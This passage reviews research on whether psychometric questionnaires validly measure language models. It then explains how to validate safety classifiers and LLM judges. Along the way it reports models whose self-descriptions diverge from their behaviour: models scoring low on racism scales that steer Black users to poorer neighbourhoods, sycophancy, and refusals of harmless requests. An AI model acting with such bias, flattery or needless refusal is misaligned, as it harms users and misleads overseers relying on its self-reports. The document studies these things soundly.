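Among the open models, bias fell only slightly as model size increased, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant for any of the five traits. Proprietary models were less biased. The typical size of their bias was the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and somewhere in between on neuroticism.

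Meyer and colleagues also compared the models' profiles from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items across 14 instruments, including some of the risk measures. An index of bias averaged 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure understates people's bias, because in an average of thousands of respondents, those who tend to agree cancel out those who tend to disagree. Still, the comparison with the median person suggests that the best models have a much smaller problem than the 81 to 90 per cent figures imply, at least on personality questions.

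### Choosing between gambles

Response habits can bias a behavioural task, just as they can bias self-description. A researcher might offer a model a series of choices between a safe payment and a lottery, and count how often it takes the lottery. If the lottery is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to seek risk. The researcher has to make the lottery option A in half of the problems, which serves the same purpose as reverse-keyed items.

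Behavioural tasks did no better than questionnaires in the experiment. When the tasks were balanced in this way, the models' choices were no longer consistent with one another. The bias index was also higher for the risk instruments (0.51) than for the personality instruments (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests than about tests of risk preference, so models may have learned more about how to answer personality tests.

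The risk task that describes gambles in words is weaker evidence than the rest, because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Many people are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses. A model that did the same would seem biased towards one position, even though it was responding to the content.

### Why a high Cronbach's alpha is no defence

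Studies that report personality scores for models often defend them with Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of agreement among a test's items. It depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r with one another, after the scorer has reversed the reverse-keyed items:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61, and their alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Ten items with that average correlation have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent.

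Cronbach's alpha can't distinguish consistent answers due to a trait from consistent answers due to a bias. Suppose respondents each have a favourite number from 1 to 5 and give it in answer to every item. On ten forward-keyed items, their answers correlate perfectly and alpha is 1. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, every respondent's total score is 30, so the total doesn't distinguish between them.

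The response equation predicts the pattern in between. Among recoded items on a reasonably long scale, the average covariance is about

(variance of trait) + (1 − 2p)² × (variance of bias).

The bias counts in full when no items are reverse-keyed and cancels out when half are, leaving only the trait. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average agreement among the models' answers, so one could predict a test's apparent reliability almost perfectly from that share, without knowing what the test was supposed to measure. On balanced instruments, the average agreement fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

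The same correlation in people was −0.41. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments, but they were still consistent on balanced ones, where only a trait could make them so.

The pattern in models held when the researchers varied whether earlier items were visible, whether they read the model's written answer or its probabilities for each option, and which end of the scale came first. The correlation was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. The researchers ran these checks only on the open models.

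A high alpha on a balanced test is better evidence, because a simple bias can't produce it, but it still doesn't establish that the test measures the intended trait. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three early models the BFI-2, a Big Five inventory with half its items reverse-keyed, and told them to answer as 100 different characters. GPT-4 averaged an alpha of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for people. But when the researchers allowed each trait to have three narrower parts, as the theory behind the BFI-2 requires, the fit improved from 0.79 to 0.90 for people and worsened from 0.78 to 0.55 for GPT-4. The usual standard is at least 0.95. GPT-4's answers were consistent with one another, but they didn't follow the pattern that gives human scores their meaning.

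### Consistent answers from newer models

Fedorinina and colleagues found alphas between 0.75 and 0.89 for their 22 models on the BFI-2, which seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. If bias had caused most of the differences between models, the alphas on a balanced inventory should have been close to zero.

Two differences between the studies may explain this. Fedorinina and colleagues tested mostly large, recent models, which Meyer and colleagues also found to be less biased. They also put a whole questionnaire into one prompt, so a model could make its answers consistent with one another. When asked to explain their answers, the models often mentioned avoiding contradictions. But in Meyer and colleagues' study, letting open models see earlier items didn't remove the bias, so the format alone is probably not enough to remove it.

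The result is good evidence that newer models can answer forward- and reverse-keyed items consistently. But the prompt described each model as a human taking a psychological questionnaire, and many of the models' explanations described simulating a balanced, hypothetical person. Such explanations may not reflect how a model produced its answers. If they are roughly right, though, the scores describe a character generated for the test.

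Other studies defend profiles as reproducible. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. A classifier could identify the model from its answers alone 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. This shows that the models differ in stable ways, but a classifier could identify a model by a stable bias just as well as by a stable trait. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable, especially within the same questionnaire. Shao and colleagues call the validity of the scores provisional.

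They also found that about 13 per cent of items had no valid answer even after up to five attempts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 38 per cent. Models often skipped items about extraversion and emotional stability, but nearly always answered those about dominance or cruelty. A score that averages the remaining items is therefore based on an uneven selection of the test's items. The language of the questions also affects scores. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which used eight languages, scores in 43 of 112 categories differed from the English ones by between 5 and 20 per cent.

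### When the prompt supplies a personality

Some of the best results for human questionnaires come from models playing a described character. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested models 1,250 times with different combinations of biographical descriptions and instructions, and found the scores reliable and valid for some models under particular prompts. Meyer and colleagues say such findings need re-examining for response bias. But the 2023 study used the same nearly balanced 300-item inventory as they did, and bias alone would have produced very little reliability on it. The simplest explanation is that a capable model can consistently play a character described to it.

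*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that answered a Big Five questionnaire in place of real people, using information about each person. Given only demographics, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b produced answers in which the items fell into the same groups as in the human data, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did not. This similarity, called configural invariance, is weaker than equal loadings and doesn't permit any comparison of scores. The agreeableness items that failed for Qwen were all reverse-keyed, so the direction of wording seems to be a problem here too.

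Neither study shows that a model has a personality when nobody has assigned it one. A safety team usually wants to know about the model in its default state, while a researcher simulating survey respondents wants the model to play a role convincingly. The evidence for using questionnaires is stronger in the second case.

A model might also pick up a personality from its regular user. Fedorinina and colleagues had 15 people complete the inventories and then give the same ones to the chatbots they normally used. Across 40 scales, the people's scores correlated with their chatbots' scores at 0.63 overall. That doesn't establish that the chatbots had adapted to their users, because some scales tend to produce higher scores than others for almost any respondent. A better test would also compare each person's scores with those of a stranger's chatbot.

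### How far the bias result reaches

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent. With only 56 respondents, some of them different sizes of the same model, the estimates are much less certain than the human ones. For agreeableness, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from +0.42 to +0.75, which is still entirely above zero. The ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate, so most of the evidence concerns open models with at most 70 billion parameters, many of which nobody would now use for serious work. More capable models have come out since.

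The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but it hides how much the answers would vary in ordinary use. The researchers doubt that more randomness would change such large effects. All the models had been through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether that training causes the bias.

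The response equation leaves out other habits, such as choosing the extreme options or staying near the middle. It also counts socially desirable answers as part of the trait. A model that claims to be kind because assistants are supposed to be will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is cruel, just as a truly kind respondent would, so reverse-keyed items can't distinguish the two. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models' answers moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they worked through more items. Even the 10 to 19 per cent of differences that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may therefore partly reflect socially desirable answering.

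Models may still have stable dispositions. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a body and a social life, and a model may answer them badly because they don't apply to it. Questions written for models might produce steadier answers, but the scores would still have to predict what a model does.

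## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model does?

A questionnaire score could be useful even if it doesn't measure a human trait. Suppose models with high neuroticism scores deleted users' files without permission more often than models with low scores. A safety team could treat a high score as a warning without believing that any model worries. The team would be relying on the questionnaire's ecological validity, which is agreement between test scores and behaviour in realistic tasks.

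Ecological validity matters most when a score affects safety decisions. If a developer releases a model because it scored low on prejudice, but the score is unrelated to how the model treats people, using the test has done harm by replacing a better check. But questionnaires cost almost nothing to run, so one that did predict behaviour would be very valuable.

### Prejudice scales and ordinary requests

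In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established tests and paired each with a task that ordinary users might set.

| Test | Example item | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | "Women are too easily offended." | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Stereotyped wording |
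| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | "Over the past few years, blacks have gotten less than they deserve." (reverse-keyed) | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Gap in how well-off the neighbourhoods are |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that upholds the value |

The scores were moderately reliable. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left most answers unchanged, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many of them. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism scale. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, kept none on the racism scale, as if it had chosen options by their position.

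The scores also correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts. Sexism and racism scores had a rank correlation of 0.47. Models that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and models that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). These estimates are rough because there were only 17 models, and the 95 per cent interval around 0.47 runs from about −0.01 to 0.78. Such correlations are part of what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and a researcher who looked only at them might have declared the tests valid.

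However, the models' scores did not match their behaviour in the tasks. The comparison covered 16 models, because one didn't follow the task instructions. For the moral values, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism, they were negative, so the models that behaved with the most bias tended to have the least prejudiced scores. Jung and colleagues describe these negative correlations as weak to strong, counting −0.37 as weak and 0.43 as moderate. In people, by contrast, earlier studies have found that scores on these scales correlate with discriminatory judgements.

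### Why the correlations might be negative

For the housing task, each model recommended five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 in a large US city. Each neighbourhood had an index score based on seven measures, such as income, rent and unemployment. The gap is the average score of the neighbourhoods recommended to white users minus the average for Black users.

| Gemma 3 model | Gap | Qwen 2.5 model | Gap |
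|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 7B | 0.86 |
| 4B | 1.43 | 14B | 1.83 |
| 12B | 2.56 | 32B | 2.66 |
| 27B | 2.37 | 72B | 3.21 |

The index adds up the seven measures, each expressed in standard deviations, so a gap of 3.21 averages nearly half a standard deviation per measure. Within a family, larger models tended to have larger gaps but lower racism scores.

Differences in capability could explain both trends. A model can steer people by race only if it has learned something about the neighbourhoods, and Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap, perhaps because its choices were nearly random. A larger model has probably also learned which answers to a racism scale are socially acceptable. If so, the negative correlation might disappear among models of similar ability, but it wouldn't become positive, so the scale would still be useless for choosing between them.

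The evidence on sexism is weaker because the measure of behaviour has a flaw. Jung and colleagues compared how often words from five categories appeared in letters about women and in letters about men. The "communal" category, for words that writers stereotypically use about women, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so letters about women contain more communal words than otherwise identical letters about men.

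Two 300-word letters, one about a woman and one about a man, can get different communal word counts even if they differ only in their pronouns. If each has 12 other communal words, three uses of "him" or "her" as an object, and ten possessives, the woman's letter has 25 communal words and the man's has 15, because the possessive "her" counts and "his" doesn't. The odds ratio is (25/275) / (15/285), or about 1.7. If the other four categories have a ratio of 1, the average is about 1.15. The models' averages ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so pronouns alone probably don't account for them. But some of the differences between models may come from how often they write "her" instead of repeating the name.

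Jung and colleagues suggest another reason for the mismatch. A blunt statement about women or Black people can trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not. The test would then measure how a model answers when the topic is obviously prejudice.

The mismatch seen with prejudice also appears with values. *GYROval* describes a study that compared open models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. The median rank correlation was 0.04. The paper also cites correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task.

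### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires written for humans might fail to predict what a chatbot does because their items don't describe things chatbots do. For example, "Women are too easily offended" is an opinion about people. Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users too readily.

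The 25 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree items found five groups and kept 100 items. The groups were nearly the same in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each. (Two of the five, boldness and verbosity, kept few reverse-keyed items, so a tendency to agree could have raised their alphas.)

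To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the behaviours without asking for them. Each of the 25 models responded to each request five times, producing 2,500 responses. Three LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations across the models.

| Factor | High scorers describe themselves as | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
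|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting to the user, engaged | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | staying in scope, withholding judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refusing ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

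People and LLM judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either set of ratings. Guardedness is the most relevant factor for safety and the one that people rated most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

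Unreliable ratings can hide a real relationship, so Contreras also corrected for noise. If the human ratings have reliability r, even a perfect predictor can correlate with them at only about √r. For guardedness, r was 0.62, so the ceiling was 0.79 and the corrected correlation is −0.14 / 0.79, or −0.18. For verbosity, r was only 0.31, so the ceiling was 0.56. The corrected correlation is about 0.7, which would make self-report a good guide to how wordy a model seems.

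The verbosity result is fragile, though. Its 95 per cent interval before correction runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity had almost no correlation with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The small sample of 25 models, some closely related, also means the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation on a single factor. The average correlation is more certain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

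Question format also mattered. For the same behaviours, Contreras had also written items that described a situation and offered four possible actions. Models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the agree-or-disagree items (average correlation of −0.07). The models may have had a particular way of answering agree-or-disagree items that didn't carry over even to another kind of survey question.

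### Validating one model's answers with another's

On responsiveness, self-report agreed much better with the LLM judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). A developer who validated the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have found good support for the responsiveness score. Checking that several judges agreed wouldn't have exposed the problem, because judges can share an error, as the safety classifiers in an earlier section did.

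One possible explanation is that judges and models have learned the same picture of a good assistant, so models describe themselves in those terms and judges reward replies that fit it. The agreement remained after adjusting for length and formatting. But the evidence for a real difference between judges and people is weak. The p-value of 0.042 wasn't corrected for the number of factors examined, and a difference that size could easily appear by chance on one of five factors.

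### Asking about one behaviour at a time

Questionnaires also predict people's single actions poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between Big Five traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed 0.20. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) lists social pressure as one reason people's actions differ from the values they report. It would be unfair to reject a questionnaire for models because it predicts single actions poorly, when it would have the same weakness with people.

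Specific questions usually predict behaviour better than general ones. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (2025) explains the correspondence principle, that a measure predicts a behaviour best when the two are equally specific. In one study of hair discrimination at work, people's attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their responses better than their general attitudes to Black people did.

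Kocielnik and colleagues applied this principle to 11 models. They asked about a specific behaviour just before a task that tested it, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The models' answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.67 for honesty about their own confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

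Kocielnik and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of self-report, but they address a different question from the other studies. They ran each model under 54 conditions, with different system prompts and levels of randomness, and tested whether it acted more cautiously under the conditions where it gave more cautious answers. This doesn't show whether the more cautious-sounding of two models is in fact more cautious, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. The relationship between answers and behaviour also varied widely between models. The average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the same answer could be reassuring from one model and worrying from another.

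The questionnaire was also still in the conversation when the task began, so a model could read its own answers and act consistently with them. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relationship collapsed for sycophancy. It remained for honesty and for implicit bias, which they measured by how far a model's word associations followed stereotypes. In deployment, the conversation usually won't include the model's earlier answers.

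For implicit bias, the correlation in the shared conversation was −0.59, so models that more firmly said they intended to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations, the opposite of what a safety team would hope for. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also report that the correlation in people is usually slightly positive, so they could have explained a positive result just as easily. A safety team could still use a dependable negative correlation for prediction if it knew about it in advance.

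The correspondence principle may explain why general prejudice scales had weak correlations with letters and housing advice, but it can't explain strongly negative ones. It also does little to explain Contreras's result, since those items described the same kinds of behaviour that the raters then judged.

Models seem to have stable tendencies that a questionnaire could in principle detect. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared nine models' behaviour when they made decisions for themselves, gave advice and carried out tasks. The same model's profiles in different settings had an average correlation of 0.76. Yet questionnaire scores differed from behaviour by an average of 22.7 percentage points, and by 40 points or more in a fifth of cases. The widest gap was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Such gaps don't by themselves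 make a questionnaire useless, because if every model overstated its impulsiveness by 20 points, the scores would still rank the models correctly.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that people should stop using human psychological tests to evaluate AI. The core of their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test score gets its meaning from a measurement model that researchers fitted to a particular population.
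2. Language models are outside that population.
3. Nobody has shown that the measurement model, or the trait behind it, carries over to them.
4. So a language model's score is not evidence that it has the human trait.

The first premise is standard in psychology. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess young children. The second could be disputed because models learn from human writing and so might answer as people do, but one would have to demonstrate that similarity, which leads back to the third premise. On the third, the evidence mostly favours Sühr and colleagues, because the models' response biases and unusual factor structures suggest that the measurement model often fails.

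The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the demand to stop using human tests. Sühr and colleagues compare a language model's personality score to the reading of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. A reading of 0 wouldn't mean the robot was dead, but if the readings reliably changed shortly before the motor failed, an engineer would have good reason to keep the monitor. The argument shows that the reading shouldn't be called a pulse, but finding out whether it is useful requires comparing it with actual failures. Jung and colleagues compared scores on the prejudice scales with what models did, and the scores predicted it poorly.

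### Results in favour of human tests

The best-known evidence against the third premise is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Jung and colleagues, it found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. Contreras reports that the paper's tests of whether the scores measured the intended traits gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 for the largest models trained to follow instructions.

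The study tested whether the scores related to anything beyond personality questionnaires by correlating them with 11 other measures that theory connects to personality, but those were also tests that the models filled in. The prejudice scales passed a similar check and still failed to predict behaviour. The study also examined a kind of behaviour. It prompted its most capable model to play characters with particular traits and analysed the text it wrote, which changed in the expected direction.

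That result is good evidence for role-play, but the character description could be producing both the score and the text. Let c be the level of extraversion that the prompt asks for, and suppose that

questionnaire score = c + e

extraversion of the text = c + u,

where e and u are unrelated errors. If c has a variance of 4 across the characters and each error has a variance of 1, the score and the text correlate at 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If every run uses the same prompt, c is constant and the correlation is zero. A questionnaire can therefore predict behaviour very well across assigned characters without containing any information about the model's behaviour when nobody has assigned one.

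Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models detailed characters made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations but didn't bring their behaviour into line with those answers. Describing a trait to a model may change its writing style without changing how often it gives in to a mistaken user.

Ranking models by their racism scores requires only that models with higher scores behave worse, not that the scale work the same way in models as in people. Jung and colleagues tested the ranking without assuming invariance between models and people, and it was wrong. The previous section's objection that full measurement invariance is too strict a requirement therefore doesn't support using the scores for prediction. It does have some force against the first three premises, because psychologists evidently learn something from imperfect instruments.

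### Would tests made for AI do better?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define traits that suit language models, some of which may overlap with human ones, and to build tests for those traits. Contreras's questionnaire does part of this, and its failure shows that replacing the human items isn't enough. Contreras never claimed that the new items would predict better, but wanted to find out whether human vocabulary caused the gap between self-report and behaviour. It doesn't seem to have caused the gap for four of the five factors.

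A defender of AI-specific tests can reply that Contreras changed the subject of the questions but still asked models to describe themselves, and that self-description may be the real weakness. Developers train models to describe themselves as careful and helpful, and that training may have little effect on how they handle an ambiguous request. On this view, a better test would give the model such a request and score its response.

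But a test made for AI can fail even if it doesn't ask the model to describe itself. *Bias in Language Models* examined three standard measures of gender bias, which are based on the words a model predicts next in short sentences about occupations. It compared them with bias in longer, more realistic outputs (children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and English-learning exercises). None of the standard measures correlated significantly with bias in the longer outputs. The model that was least biased on the short tests was also least biased in the longer outputs no more often than would be expected by chance.

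## How to re-validate an instrument for model outputs

Tests made for people can fail on a model, and so can tests made for models, so anyone who relies on a score needs evidence from the outputs they care about. Gathering that evidence takes nine steps:

1. State the decision that the score will support.
2. Define the construct for model outputs.
3. Sample from the actual models, languages and uses.
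4. Have people label the sample without seeing the scores.
5. Estimate the error rates for each model and group.
6. Reset the threshold.
7. Compare the scores with an outside criterion.
8. Fix the version.
9. Name the events that will trigger a new check.

A hypothetical company runs a homework chatbot in English and Spanish and is trying out a new model. The company's existing toxicity classifier, which its makers tested on human comments, flags 6 per cent of the new model's replies.

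### The decision and the construct

The company will release the new model only if fewer than 2 per cent of its replies are harmful. It should write this rule down before seeing any test results, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the results.

The rule also determines what the company has to measure. It needs to know the overall rate of harm, but not which replies are harmful. To compare the new model with the old one, it would need error rates for both. To block harmful replies automatically, it would also need most of the flags to be right.

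Next, the company has to define a harmful chatbot reply. It chooses replies that insult the user or demean a group of people, unless the user needs the words for an assignment, such as an essay on wartime propaganda. Labellers also need rules for hard cases. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, warns that safety classifiers may misjudge replies that combine a refusal with unsafe help. Another hard case is dangerous instructions that wouldn't work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted these as harmful because the model had tried to comply, but the paper also cites research arguing that such answers exaggerate the real risk. Either rule is defensible, but the choice affects the harm rate.

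### Sampling and labelling

Testing a classifier on data held back from its own training set is a common shortcut that can badly mislead. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, reports that a safety classifier scored 0.834 on held-back data but only 0.448 on the competition's test data, which came from a different distribution. The company should therefore sample its own trial conversations, including refusals, because users see those too. If it also wants to know what happens when users try to provoke the chatbot, it needs a separate sample, since mixing the two would change the base rate.

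The labellers shouldn't know the classifier's scores, which could influence their judgement. The two people who checked the LLM judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* saw only the prompt and the reply, not the model's name, its training method or any automatic label. The company's labellers should also see the earlier conversation.

Human labellers also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of harmful cases when such cases are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this problem on a medical crowdsourcing platform where a fifth of the unlabelled cases were positive. They recommend giving labellers feedback on practice cases with a higher share of positives, asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and then recalibrating those probabilities. The company could mix in practice replies, half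 of them harmful, and tell labellers how they did on those.

At least two people should label part of the sample so that the company can measure how well they agree. Raw agreement can look too good when harm is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two LLM judges agreed on 95.2 per cent of 250 replies. But each judge rated only about one reply in twelve as unsafe, and judges who flagged that many at random would agree about 85 per cent of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

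kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two judges had a kappa of 0.67, which most researchers would call substantial but is less impressive than 95.2 per cent.

### Correcting the flagged share

The share of replies that a classifier flags includes false alarms and leaves out the harm it misses. If the company knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for both:

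harm rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests. The result depends heavily on where the error rates come from.

| Error rates measured on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.85 = 1.2% |
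| The new model's replies | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.57 = 5.3% |

The company would release the model if it used the error rates from human comments, but not if it used those from the model's own replies. Correcting with the wrong error rates is worse here than not correcting at all, because the raw 6 per cent is much closer to 5.3 per cent than 1.2 per cent is.

When harm is rare, a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity in the first row were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 0.96, the rate would be 2.3 per cent, which is over the limit.

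A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it marks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected difference excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

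The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by this number, so it magnifies errors when the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When Fiedler corrected each model's score using the judge's error rates on that model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

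Using the same judge error rates across models was risky even on maths questions, where the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the models. It turned a true 0.3-point lead for Gemma into an 8.9-point lead for Qwen. Fiedler advises evaluators to report whether they corrected the results, whether they measured error rates separately for each model, and how uncertain those rates are. If the rates look bad, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a more flattering result.

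### What the labels cost

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

harmful replies. For a sensitivity near 0.60 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 369. Only 5.3 per cent of replies are harmful, so labellers would have to read roughly 7,000 random replies to find that many. At a minute each, that is nearly 120 hours of work for one person. Estimating sensitivity separately for English and Spanish would take about twice as long.

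But the release decision doesn't require knowing the sensitivity. Labellers would find about 26 harmful replies in a random sample of 500, which puts the harm rate between about 3 and 7 per cent, already enough to hold the model back.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than counting the human labels. By their formula, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is more precise only if between 17 and 83 per cent of cases are positive. At a harm rate of about 5 per cent, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be around 0.96. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

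Measuring the classifier's error rates is therefore worthwhile mainly if the company will use them repeatedly, for example to monitor the chatbot weekly, or wants to act on individual replies.

### Sampling by score band

Harmful replies tend to get higher classifier scores, so the company can find them faster by dividing replies into score bands and labelling a larger share of those in the high bands.

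| Score band | Replies | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 400 | 212 | 3,180 |
| Just below the threshold | 14,000 | 600 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Low | 80,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 720 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 281 | 5,300 |

Each labelled reply has to be weighted by the number of replies it represents, which is 15 for a flagged reply (6,000 / 400) and 80 for one in the low band. The weighted harm rate is 5.3 per cent and the weighted sensitivity is 0.60 (3,180 / 5,300). The unweighted figures would be 14 per cent and 0.75, because the sample deliberately over-represents flagged replies.

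These 2,000 labels estimate the sensitivity to within about 7 points, compared with 9 points for 2,000 labels on randomly chosen replies. Getting to within 5 points would take about 3,800 labels instead of 7,000. The reduction isn't larger because much of the uncertainty comes from the low band, where nine harmful replies represent 720. If the labellers had found 14 instead of nine, the estimated sensitivity would have been 0.56.

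*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem. The researchers wanted to know how many of the real flaws their automatic scanner caught. They chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts where they could, but still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed flaws, and their sensitivity estimates had wide intervals.

According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), even badly calibrated scores are useful for this method if they separate outputs with different error rates.

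If the company wanted only the overall harm rate, it could label the same share of every band. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend this as a starting point in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. Labelling some bands more heavily gave larger gains in some of their data sets, but it gave worse results where the automatic scores suggested little uncertainty and people's judgements varied. They also used a small pilot sample to decide how many labels each band should get. On one data set this reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems, but the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. On preference data it helped in only one of eight settings.

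### Few human labels and many automatic ones

Another way to save labels is prediction-powered inference, which starts from a random human-labelled sample and uses automatic scores to correct for its bad luck:

estimate = harmful share of sample + λ × (flagged share of all replies − flagged share of sample).

Suppose labellers find 26 harmful replies in a random sample of 500, or 5.2 per cent. The classifier flags 8 per cent of the sample but only 6 per cent of all replies, so harmful replies are probably overrepresented in the sample. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls by half of that 2-point difference, to 4.2 per cent.

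As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased. The classifier's quality affects only how much the method helps. For this company's classifier, the best λ is about 0.5, and if the classifier had scored a very large number of replies, 500 human labels would give about the same precision as 700 without it. For a useless classifier, the best λ would be zero, and the estimate would use only the human labels.

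The savings in practice are similar. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human annotations of search results with judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet, an early model. This reduced the standard error by 21 per cent, about as much as adding 18 human annotations would have.

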